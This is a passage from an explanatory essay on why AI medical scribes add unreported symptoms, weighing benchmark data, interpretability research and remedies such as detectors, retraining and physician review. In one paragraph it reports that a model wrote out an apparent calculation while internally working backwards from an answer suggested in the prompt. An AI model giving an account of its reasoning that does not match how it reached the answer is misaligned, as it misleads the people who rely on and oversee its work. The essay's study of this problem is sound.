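where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. A single slip among the 24 answers to a group therefore takes away two thirds of the group's score. By this harsh measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7, and the five best models averaged 85.8.

About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, a problem that has little to do with written transcripts. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent by the same measure. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent.

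The error that matters most to the critics was rarer, making up 8 per cent of the wrong answers. In these cases, a model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known puzzle in which a detail had been changed. Such errors made up roughly 0.8 per cent of all answers across the 18 models. The figure is approximate because another language model sorted the errors. It also doesn't show how often such errors occur in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

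People also made this kind of mistake. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four human test-takers named a real treaty. People working without tools answered 91 per cent of the final questions correctly, but that figure is a little high because the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three out of four people solved.

Among the 12 best models, when a group of four questions caused any errors, usually only one question was responsible, and the model got the other three right every time. A missing ability should have caused errors across the whole group. But the errors weren't all random slips. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try, and its chance of at least one correct answer rose only to 97.9 per cent with four tries. It repeatedly failed nearly all the remaining questions, though it solved close variants easily. If a medical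 summariser behaves the same way, one patient's wording could produce an added symptom in every draft, and regenerating the note would not reveal the problem.

### Proofs nobody had written

Mathematics provides the best evidence against the view that models only complete familiar patterns. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples from 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the best-known open problem about prime numbers for more than a century, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

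As with the new Olympiad problems, no model could have copied these proofs from its training text. Plausible wording would not have been enough either, because the proofs had to pass a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

A critic can answer that a system whose attempts nearly always fail can still find a proof if it makes many attempts and keeps whatever passes. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. If these were 10,000 independent attempts, which is unrealistic, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent.

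But making many attempts helps only if each has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose a proof needs 30 decisions, each with ten plausible-looking options, only one of which works. Someone choosing blindly would succeed on average once in 10^30 attempts, and 10,000 attempts would improve the odds only to one in 10^26. The agents must have been choosing much better than that, on a problem whose answer was not in the training text.

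There is a dispute over how much of the idea was the model's own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, the proof is weaker evidence of original thinking, though the agents would still have had to turn the method into an argument that the checker accepts.

The proofs are strong evidence against the critics' broad conclusion that everything a model writes is pattern completion in the crude sense of putting usual words together. They don't refute the claim that models lack conscious understanding, or show that an AI scribe reasons about the patient in front of it, since reasoning in one task doesn't guarantee reasoning in another.

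### Why both can be real

A mathematician who proves new theorems may still write last year's date on a form in January. There are at least three reasons to expect the same mixture of understanding and habit in language models.

A model that makes errors in medical notes could still do very well at mathematics if it had thousands of attempts at a proof and a checker to reject the bad ones, because only one attempt has to succeed. A clinic usually gets one draft of a note, and no program can certify that every line matches what the patient said. Every sentence in that draft has to be right, so even a low error rate per sentence leaves errors in many notes.

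The amount of reasoning a model does can also affect its accuracy. Kelly and colleagues ran the same models at high and low reasoning effort. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for getting all 16 answers right fell from 97.5 per cent at high effort to 55.1 per cent at low effort, though some other models barely changed. A company that sets its scribe to answer quickly and cheaply may therefore get much worse results than the underlying model can produce.

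The third reason is that routine text gives a model more chances to repeat a standard phrase or answer where it doesn't apply. "Nausea" is often followed by "and vomiting", and a well-known riddle has a well-known answer, while an unsolved problem has no standard answer to repeat. Learned expectations can do the most damage in tasks that look too familiar to need any thought, as much clinical note-writing does.

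In some of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model showed one of the two abilities but not the other within a single answer. Kelly and colleagues identified 132 cases, mostly from small, fast models, in which the model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. Anyone who saw only the last line would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

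## What happens inside a model that reads about a patient

A model's output isn't enough to establish how the model produced it, because a model can work correctly until the last line and get that line wrong, or write a correct note by repeating familiar patterns. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also record the numbers it computes before writing each word, change some of them, and see whether the word changes. This is difficult because there are billions of these numbers and none are labeled.

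### Heads, layers and features

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the list of numbers that represents each token. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. When the model is about to write the word after "nausea and", one head might bring in something from the patient's sentence about stomach pain. The rest comes from a feed-forward layer, which works on one token's list at a time and has no access to the others. Researchers often treat feed-forward layers as the main store of what a model learned in training, so the link between nausea and vomiting may well be there. If x is the list, h is what the heads add and f is what the feed-forward layer adds, each layer computes

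new x = old x + h + f

After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because the list is a running sum, researchers can estimate how much each head or feed-forward layer raised or lowered the score of a particular token.

A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that appear when the text is about a particular thing, such as pregnancy or Texas. To test whether a head or a feature matters, they intervene by switching it off or turning it up while the model runs. Unlike a counterfactual test, which changes the patient's record, an intervention changes the model's activity and keeps the record the same.

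### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models about it. One hidden sentence was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The researchers scored each attention head by how often it focused on the token in the hidden sentence that the model was currently writing. A head that did this for nine tokens of a ten-token answer would score 0.9. In every model they examined, only about one head in twenty scored above 0.1.

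When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring copying heads in a version of Llama 2, the model recommended going to the beach, an answer that was fluent but not in the text. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made much less difference. Switching off copying heads barely changed answers that a model could give from memory.

The kind of error depended on how many heads were disabled. With only the strongest disabled, models tended to give part of the answer, such as the sandwich without the park. With more disabled, they began to make up answers. Omissions and unsupported additions in medical notes may therefore sometimes have the same cause, a partial or complete failure to copy from the record. The undamaged models also sometimes made up answers, and when they did, the copying heads attended mostly to the first token of the input instead of the hidden sentence.

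This is strong evidence that faithfulness to a text depends on a small part of the network, and that the rest can produce fluent text without it. But the text always contained the answer, as in *ClashEval*. If a patient's record never mentions vomiting, even perfect copying heads have nothing to copy about it.

### When recall competes with copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and checked whether the next word was "Google", copied from the prompt, or "Apple", recalled from training. GPT-2 recalled the true answer in 4 per cent of cases, and the larger Pythia model did so in 30 per cent.

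The researchers then multiplied two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values by five, and three of Pythia's 270,848, which raised the share of recalled answers to 50 per cent in both models. The heads responsible focused on "Google" and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". Something similar could happen to a patient's denial if a head lowered the score of what the patient said, leaving the usual phrase with the highest score. It can't happen in the same way when the symptom isn't mentioned in the record, because there is no copied word to suppress.

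Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and largely confirmed it for those two models. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, however, similar changes to the most influential heads raised the share of recalled answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Turning the prompt's second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised GPT-2's share from 5 to almost 50 per cent without any change to its heads. Much of the original copying apparently came from repeating a sentence the model had just read. More than half the original prompts also concerned cars or electronics, and many of these contained the true answer because the product's name includes its maker's, as in "Honda Aviator".

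A "copying head" may not always play the same role. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that drew mainly on the prompt and heads that drew mainly on memory swapped roles when the strength of the conflict between prompt and memory changed slightly.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to medical summaries. It used responses from a Llama 2 model, including news summaries, in which people had marked the unsupported statements. The researchers measured how closely the words being written resembled the parts of the source that each attention head focused on, and how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's predictions. In responses with unsupported statements, the resemblance was lower for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and the later feed-forward layers changed the predictions more.

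The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because an invented statement will usually resemble the source less than a faithful one, whatever caused it. The interventions are better evidence. When Sun and colleagues disrupted the copying heads or amplified the feed-forward layers they suspected, the probability of truthful responses fell more than when they did the same to other heads and layers. They also tried the reverse, strengthening the copying heads and weakening those feed-forward layers whenever their measures indicated a likely error. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the resulting text more truthful "to a certain extent". *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) shifted the balance between copying and memory by training a model to reuse its source's wording. The trained model gave lower scores to words it recalled from memory.

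In Sun and colleagues' model, the attention heads found the right passage more often than they missed it, but the model lost the information at a later stage. So an AI scribe could focus on the right line of a transcript and still write something else.

### How "vomiting" might get written

No study described here has traced an invented symptom through a model as it wrote a medical note. The explanation below is a hypothesis based on the experiments above, and its numbers are made up.

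Suppose a patient has reported nausea and stomach pain, and the model has written "nausea and" so far. Its copying heads bring in "stomach pain" from the transcript, while its feed-forward layers add the words that usually follow that phrase.

| Contribution to the score | "vomiting" | "stomach pain" |
|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 0 | 7 |
| Feed-forward layers | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 8 |

If these are the only two candidates, the exponential rule gives "vomiting" a probability of 4.7 per cent. Suppose the copying heads contribute only 3 points to "stomach pain", perhaps because the consultation is long and the patient mentioned the pain only once. The totals become 5 for "vomiting" and 4 for "stomach pain", and the probability of "vomiting" rises to 73 per cent, even though the association between nausea and vomiting is no stronger.

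In this example, the record supports a symptom that competes with vomiting, but it does not count against vomiting directly. If the patient had reported only nausea, the model would have no second symptom to copy.

Copying can also cause the error. If the doctor asks "Any vomiting?" and the microphone misses the answer, an attention head may copy "vomiting" from the question. The added symptom would then have come from the transcript, and stronger copying would make the error more likely. Someone who saw only the note would probably attribute the error to the model's training.

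The trace may also overstate the strength of recall. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), an earlier study put an irrelevant passage before questions that models could answer from memory, and the models disregarded the learned answer more than 60 per cent of the time. If even an irrelevant text weakens recall that much, a transcript that doesn't mention vomiting might still weaken the model's tendency to produce the word.

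A third possibility is that the model has an internal signal that information is missing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported finding one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It didn't recognise the name and declined to answer. Features associated with being unable to answer seem to be active by default when the model responds to a user. A famous name such as Michael Jordan makes them less active. When the researchers artificially strengthened the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin.

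The signal can fail without any tampering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features for known people and answers, and when the researchers turned those features down far enough, the model declined to answer. The error apparently came from treating a familiar name as a known answer. Nausea is a very familiar subject, so a similar error could occur when a record contains nothing about vomiting. This is a guess, because the experiments tested questions about people, not summaries.

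### A diagnosis that nobody mentioned

Queloz and Beckmann's example of a pregnant patient comes from Lindsey and colleagues. The patient is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and blood tests show slightly raised liver enzymes. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which one other symptom to ask about and traced how it chose its answer, "visual disturbances".

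Those findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that can affect eyesight. The prompt never used the word, but features that respond to discussions of preeclampsia became active. The pregnancy contributed most to this activation, followed by the blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine, which were the model's two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, which can cause similar pain, were also active.

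To test whether the unstated diagnosis affected the answer, the researchers turned down the preeclampsia features without changing the prompt. The features for disturbed vision and the other signs also became inactive, and the model was now most likely to suggest asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

Queloz and Beckmann explain why this counts against simple parroting. An important route to "visual disturbances" ran through the diagnosis, and blocking that route produced a sensible question about the rival diagnosis. If the model had only learned that certain words appear together, the connections should have run directly from the words in the prompt to the symptom.

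This may still be association, only with two links. The model may have learned that these findings go with preeclampsia and that preeclampsia goes with disturbed vision, without grasping how the disease works, and the experiment can't rule that out. But associations between conditions and symptoms, which doctors also rely on when they use an illness script, are more useful than associations between neighbouring words.

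A model can use direct shortcuts alongside a longer route through intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model a simpler question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas acting as an intermediate step, and when they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model also had more direct connections that favoured Austin.

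The other medical cases were similarly mixed. In one, the model suggested asking a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The swelling and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, as a doctor might expect. Features for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart also made the model more likely to suggest the question, but the man's symptoms did little to activate them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had weighed the two conditions against each other.

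### The same step in a question and a summary

In a summary of the same case, "visual disturbances" would be an unsupported addition. The model's internal computation could be identical up to the point where it has to treat disturbed vision as a possibility to investigate rather than a symptom the patient reported.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar problem in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated (4 + 5) × 3, features for the sum pushed it towards writing "9", the intermediate result. Other features that responded to the upcoming multiplication helped it use the 9 to reach 27. An invented symptom could also be an intermediate result. The model would have correctly worked out what often accompanies the patient's illness, then written it down because the instruction to summarise had too little effect.

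Researchers could test this by finding a summary with an added symptom, identifying any unstated diagnosis represented inside the model, and weakening that representation. If the symptom disappeared while the rest of the summary stayed the same, the diagnosis probably produced it. If the symptom remained, a direct link from "nausea" to "vomiting" would become a more likely explanation. Either result would support the critics' claim that training contributed to the error, but the first would be evidence against the idea that the model relied only on associations between words.

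### A board game and the planets

There is a wider dispute about whether a model can represent a whole situation, such as everything a patient has reported and denied, and not just one piece of it, such as an unstated diagnosis. The best-known experiment on this question uses the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million games. The training data included no boards or rules, but the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

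Memorising games can't explain this, because another version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate small program, to work out the colour of each square from the numbers inside the model. At the model's best layer, the probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when it used a model with random numbers.

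A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers so that the probe's output for one disc changed to the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about the position of the discs and used it to choose moves.

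Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether such models can apply what they have learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which according to Newton is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas to fit a set of results never recovered this law from the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and in three of them the force didn't depend on distance at all. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

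The researchers found a similar weakness in Othello. When they trained a model further to report the whole board, the board it reported often had some squares wrong but still implied the correct set of legal moves. The model seemed to have kept only "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

That kind of shortcut would be a problem in medicine. One patient with nausea might have vomited, while another's record doesn't mention vomiting. A model could represent the two in much the same way if the notes in its training text usually continued the same way for both. It might then write good notes for most patients without keeping track of which patient reported which symptoms.

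The two Othello results are compatible. Li and colleagues showed that a model used information about the board for the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues showed that their models didn't readily apply such information to other tasks. A model that fails after further training may still have the information, because the extra training may not have made use of it. The models in these experiments were small and trained on one kind of sequence, so they are a poor guide to how a large language model handles a consultation. The experiments do show that accurate predictions don't require a full model of the situation, and that word-by-word training can produce more than memorised sequences.

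Probes can also miss what a model represents. A simple, or linear, probe misread at least 20 per cent of squares when applied to Li and colleagues' model, but a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found a linear representation. Vafa and colleagues explain that the result depends on whether the researcher labels the discs by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is. Similarly, a researcher who probed a medical model for whether a patient had vomited might miss the model's representation if it was closer to whether vomiting had been mentioned.

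### What the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. So the preeclampsia case shows that a model can use an unstated diagnosis, but not how often this happens. The method also traces connections in a simplified copy of the model, which doesn't reproduce it perfectly. Interventions on the real model partly make up for this, although in the experiments on unknown names the researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get an effect.

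Lindsey and colleagues' method takes the focus of each attention head as given. It can show that high blood pressure activated preeclampsia features, but not why a head attended to one line of the record rather than another. For explaining an added symptom, this is the most important gap. Studies of copying heads show which parts of a text a model copies, but reveal little about the concepts it forms from them. Fully explaining why a model wrote "vomiting" would require both kinds of research.

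Attention weights alone are also an unreliable explanation of a model's decisions. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) describes them as useful for seeing how information moves through a model, but not as faithful explanations. *From Attribution to Abstention* used them to flag unsupported statements in clinical summaries, and found that how well this worked depended on whether the model had extra training on medical data.

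A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong, so researchers also need to look inside the model. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a cosine it couldn't calculate, and the prompt suggested an answer. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but internally it had worked backwards from the suggestion. Medical explanations may be unreliable for other reasons. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) compared models' written reasoning on clinically similar cases and found no evidence that they used a consistent overall scheme, even though their diagnoses were good. A model's statement that it added vomiting because of the patient's diagnosis would therefore need checking like any other claim.

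Recent work has mostly made these methods faster. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that earlier studies relied on people's ad hoc judgements about what each feature meant, and they automated this step. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group and label the features, and it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 problems like the one about Dallas. Such tools could make it practical to examine hundreds of summaries instead of a few chosen cases.

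But the labels can't be more reliable than the features they describe. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) looked for features in a small model trained on hospital records. When the researchers repeated the search from a different random starting point, only 21 per cent of the features reappeared. Changing individual features usually had more effect than random changes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

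The best medical evidence still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is more than two years old. Much more capable models have since replaced it, and outside researchers can't run these experiments on models whose internal numbers the companies keep private. The newer models may copy from a record more reliably, diagnose from it more accurately, or both. Better copying should make added symptoms rarer, but a model that only diagnosed better would have more plausible symptoms to add.

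## What removes added symptoms, and what that shows

Finding out what stops a model from adding symptoms can help explain why it adds them. Suppose a model writes "vomiting" for a patient who reported only nausea, and a one-line instruction stops it. Because the instruction doesn't retrain the model or add information about the patient, this would suggest the model could already separate what she reported from what similar patients usually report, but had failed to do so. If the symptom disappears only after engineers retrain the model or another program points out the error, critics who say the model lacked that ability have a stronger case. That evidence still isn't conclusive, because retraining can change how readily a model uses an ability it already had.

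A remedy also has to keep the symptoms that the patient did report. A model that wrote almost nothing would add almost nothing.

### Permission to write "not mentioned"

In each of their first eleven experiments, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to leave out anything that its source didn't mention and to write "not mentioned" where information was missing. Some prompts added that every decision was "life or death". Even so, the experiment in which GPT-4 worked from a list of facts produced more than a quarter of all the additions in the study.

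The instruction was therefore not enough, but it may have helped. All eleven prompts included it, so comparing them can't show how many additions it prevented. Some prompts also contained demands that conflicted with the instruction. One told the model always to state whether the patient had drug allergies, which it may not be able to tell if nobody asked. Major additions increased when the team replaced that prompt with a customised template for the model to fill in.

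In Usman's tests, the newer GPT-5.5 stopped inventing entries once the form accepted "insufficient evidence", as one would expect if it could already detect when evidence was missing. The smaller models kept inventing entries even with that option.

A model could be using "not mentioned" as just another stock phrase, so a tester has to check where the phrase appears. Suppose a form lists 20 symptoms and the patient reported five. A model that writes "not mentioned" 20 times adds no unreported symptoms and gets 15 entries right, but it hasn't separated the reported symptoms from the rest. To do that, it also has to fill in the other five correctly.

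### Turning the transcript into a list of facts

With the list of facts, there were 2.2 additions per note, compared with 0.3 in the rest of the study, and the notes also left out more. The list was an attempt to make notes more accurate. One might expect it to reduce additions, because a list of what the patient said shouldn't include vomiting if she never mentioned it.

The additions may have increased because GPT-4 wrote each note from the list and not from the conversation. "The patient has chest pain" and "the patient is stressed" could both be accurate entries, but a list doesn't show whether the doctor connected them. A model that has to turn separate facts into a coherent note may supply the connection itself. GPT-4's learned associations were the same throughout, so the increase would come from the model having less of the record when it wrote the note.

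Other ways of dividing the work have produced better results. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* describes a system for newborn intensive care that writes each section of a summary from the clinical notes relevant to that section. Its summaries scored higher than clinicians' summaries on all five measures, including avoiding hallucinations. But the scoring rewarded agreement with the chart, so clinicians could lose points for including something they had seen but nobody had charted. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, sharing a task among several AI agents lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6 to 20.6 per cent and omissions from 38.5 to 24.5 per cent. However, that task was advising on stroke treatment, where a model is supposed to go beyond the record.

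### Asking the model to look again

In a 2023 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Peter Lee, Sébastien Bubeck and Joseph Petro described GPT-4 making an error of this kind. Its note on a consultation gave a body mass index that had no basis in the transcript. When they gave GPT-4 the transcript and the note in a separate session and asked it to check one against the other, it found the invented figure.

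This bears directly on the narrower version of premise 3, that a system which understood the case would rarely confirm an unsupported entry when asked to check it. GPT-4 didn't confirm this one. The fresh session may have mattered, because the model was checking a finished note rather than continuing its own text. But this is one example, chosen by authors who worked for Microsoft and its subsidiary Nuance, which sells software for writing clinical notes.

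Asgari's team tested a second look more systematically by having a model review and revise the draft. For a prompt known to produce many errors, the revised notes had fewer major additions and major omissions than notes from a similar prompt without the review. For one of the better prompts, the revised notes had slightly fewer minor additions. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the review may not explain all of the improvement.

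GPT-4 did badly at finding additions in one study. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two final-year medical students mark every unsupported statement in 100 model-written summaries. With its best instructions, GPT-4 found about a fifth of the 114 statements they marked, and only 13 per cent of the passages it flagged matched theirs. The task was hard for people too. Working separately, the two students both found only 59 per cent of the statements on the final list. Many of these statements were single words, such as "mild" before "pneumonia", which are much easier to miss than an invented body mass index.

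Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, compared several remedies on the same task. The models had to turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into instructions for the patient to take home. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each text counted the errors. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, separate statements the record didn't support from statements it contradicted:

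| Remedy | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| The model revises its own draft | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| It revises with help from MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| It revises with help from MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training to prefer corrected summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Training on doctors' own summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |

A second look without help removed most of the contradictions but increased the number of unsupported statements, so the totals showed no improvement. The two errors require different checks. The model can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, such as "no vomiting" from the patient and "vomiting" in the summary. If nobody mentioned vomiting, the model has to go through the whole record and notice that nothing there supports the word.

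On this evidence, the critics are right about how Llama 3.1 8B handles information missing from a record. When it reread its own output, it didn't reliably distinguish what the record contained from what would be usual. However, the counts are small and the test set comes from only 20 hospital stays, so the rise from 21 to 29 could easily be chance. GPT-4's correction of the body mass index also shows that a larger model can sometimes notice when a record lacks information.

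A newer model doesn't necessarily start with fewer of these errors. With only a prompt, GPT-5 made 36 in the same study, more than Llama 3.1 8B did. Longer or more helpful instructions to the patient may give a model more opportunities to add something. The count also depends on the standard of marking, since Hegselmann's annotators had found only nine errors in GPT-4's summaries of 20 hospital stays.

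### Help from a detector

Of the two aids in the table, MedCat is a program that matches medical terms in the summary against those in the source, using standard medical vocabularies. MedAlign is a set of annotation guidelines that the researchers turned into a prompt, with categories such as unsupported procedures and medications. After each check, Llama revised the passages the detector had flagged. This process repeated until the detector found nothing more or it reached the researchers' limit on rounds.

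Only the MedAlign version reduced unsupported statements. It also cut unsupported conditions, the category closest to an added symptom, from eight to four. Naming the kinds of statement to look for may have turned a vague request to improve the draft into a series of specific searches.

Removing added symptoms with a detector is useful to a clinic, but it provides little evidence about whether the model understood the case, because the detector identifies the unsupported symptoms. Once the detector has marked "vomiting" as unsupported, even a very simple program can delete it.

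The kind of detector also matters. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) created test cases by removing facts from conversations between patients and clinicians, which is close to the situation of the patient with nausea. It reports that general-purpose detectors struggled with clinical summaries, while detectors built on language models generalized well from these artificial errors to natural ones. This suggests that language models can notice when a record doesn't support a statement, at least when that is their only task. However, a detector's score on the artificial errors did not reliably predict its score on natural ones, so a vendor's results on artificial errors may not hold in a clinic.

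### Training on cleaner summaries

Some training examples teach a model to add details. Hegselmann and colleagues found 286 unsupported statements in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. Most were probably not mistakes, because the researchers compared each summary with only one section of the hospital record, and a doctor may have known about a symptom from another section or from talking to the patient. But a model trained on that section and the finished summary learns that good summaries include information missing from their source.

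The researchers trained one copy of Llama 2 70B on the 100 original summaries and another on the same summaries with the unsupported statements removed or replaced. The first copy averaged 2.60 unsupported statements per summary and the second 1.55. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 across 20 test summaries. The second copy left out no more key facts than the first, so it hadn't improved just by including less.

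The number of additions varied a lot from one summary to the next. If the two sets of 20 are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(2.39²/20 + 1.99²/20) ≈ 0.70

where 2.39 and 1.99 are the standard deviations. The drop of 1.05 is only one and a half times as large, so chance could account for it. Both copies summarised the same 20 cases, though, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than this calculation implies.

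Seethakantha's study supports the same conclusion. Training Llama 3.1 8B on doctors' summaries nearly doubled its errors, from 29 to 57. If the researchers used each of the 20 hospital stays once, the 57 errors come to 2.85 per summary, almost exactly the 2.86 that Hegselmann's annotators found in the doctors' summaries. The match may be partly luck, but we would expect it if training pushes a model's error rate towards the rate in its examples.

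These results support premise 2, that training produces the additions, and unlike most of the earlier evidence, they come from medicine. But they concern a general habit of going beyond the source. Removing unsupported statements from 100 summaries can hardly have changed what Llama 2 had learned from far more text about which symptoms occur together. The cleaned summaries would still mention nausea and vomiting together whenever the source did. Retraining probably changed how freely the model used that knowledge in a summary. It can therefore remove an error without giving the model any new understanding, and needing to retrain a model doesn't prove that it lacked the ability.

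GPT-4 changed less. The researchers put five example summaries in its prompt instead of retraining it. It made 0.70 additions per summary with the original examples, 0.40 with cleaned ones and 0.45 with none, so cleaning the examples mostly just removed the harm the original ones had caused.

Preference training produced the largest improvement in the table. Seethakantha and colleagues paired each draft with its corrected version and adjusted the model to make the corrected version more likely relative to the draft. After this training, the model wrote summaries without needing a detector. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, and unsupported conditions from 8 to 3. The clinicians also rated the summaries as more relevant, so it is unlikely that the model had merely become terse.

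The eight contradictions remained, however. A model that had learned to read the record more carefully should have made fewer of both kinds of error. This one may have learned to avoid the kinds of statement that tend to be unsupported, which a critic could fairly call better pattern-matching rather than a better understanding of the patient. Clinics would still want the improvement, but it may not hold for all models. The same training halved the errors of an even smaller Llama model, from 26 to 13, but reduced those of Google's Gemma 3 4B only from 15 to 13. A single clinician counted the errors for those two models.

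### Linking each statement to its source

Software can also attach a reference to each statement so readers can check it. The system in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* uses GPT-4o to summarise hospital admissions, and gives the type and date of the note behind each item. It also highlights places where notes conflict. An AI scribe could similarly link each sentence to a line in the transcript.

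Accurate linking would expose the added symptom, because no line from the patient mentions vomiting. But a model could link the whole phrase "nausea and vomiting" to the patient's remark that she felt sick. A reader in a hurry might open the link, find the nausea and move on. Requiring a separate link for every symptom would make the added one harder to miss.

The system in the Stanford pilot added citations to its drafts, and errors were reportedly rare. The pilot didn't test a version without citations, so nobody can tell how much they contributed. TechTarget quotes the researchers' conclusion that such systems "may be deployed safely" with appropriate guardrails. One of those guardrails was a physician who could edit or ignore every draft.

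### What doctors catch

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint posted in October 2026, reports a randomised trial in a children's emergency department that measured how well doctors correct AI-drafted discharge papers. An open model running on the hospital's own computers drafted discharge papers for 58 children, and doctors edited 48 of the drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

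The results for added symptoms are better than the title suggests. Doctors caught about four in five additions, although with only 22 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent. At most four of the 58 signed documents still contained an added symptom. Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians, written with or without AI, to be seriously consequential. But these doctors had just seen the children, and a doctor who signs a stack of notes at the end of the day might do worse.

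Wrongly expanded abbreviations may be a better guide to how doctors would respond to a plausible symptom that a model added. "MS" in a medical note can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A model that picks the more common meaning may be wrong about the patient, but the result reads naturally and seems to match something in the chart. Yesil suggests that doctors skim past such expansions because they are plausible, whereas they notice a claim with no support in the chart.

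"Vomiting" has no support in the chart either, but it would not stand out. Few doctors have time to compare every line of a note with what they heard, so they are likely to check what surprises them. A doctor will look again if the note for a patient with stomach pain mentions psychedelic mushrooms, but not if it mentions "nausea and vomiting," because the doctor expects those symptoms together for much the same reason that the model wrote them. The doctor may even remember hearing about the vomiting, as Bower's readers remembered steps that their story had left out.

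This makes a doctor a weaker safeguard than the overall catch rate implies. If a model adds a symptom to 2 per cent of notes and doctors miss one addition in five, 0.4 per cent of signed notes will contain an added symptom. If the model adds only the most plausible symptoms and doctors miss three in five of those, the figure rises to 1.2 per cent. No trial described here has measured how often doctors miss the most plausible additions, so these numbers only illustrate how much that rate matters.

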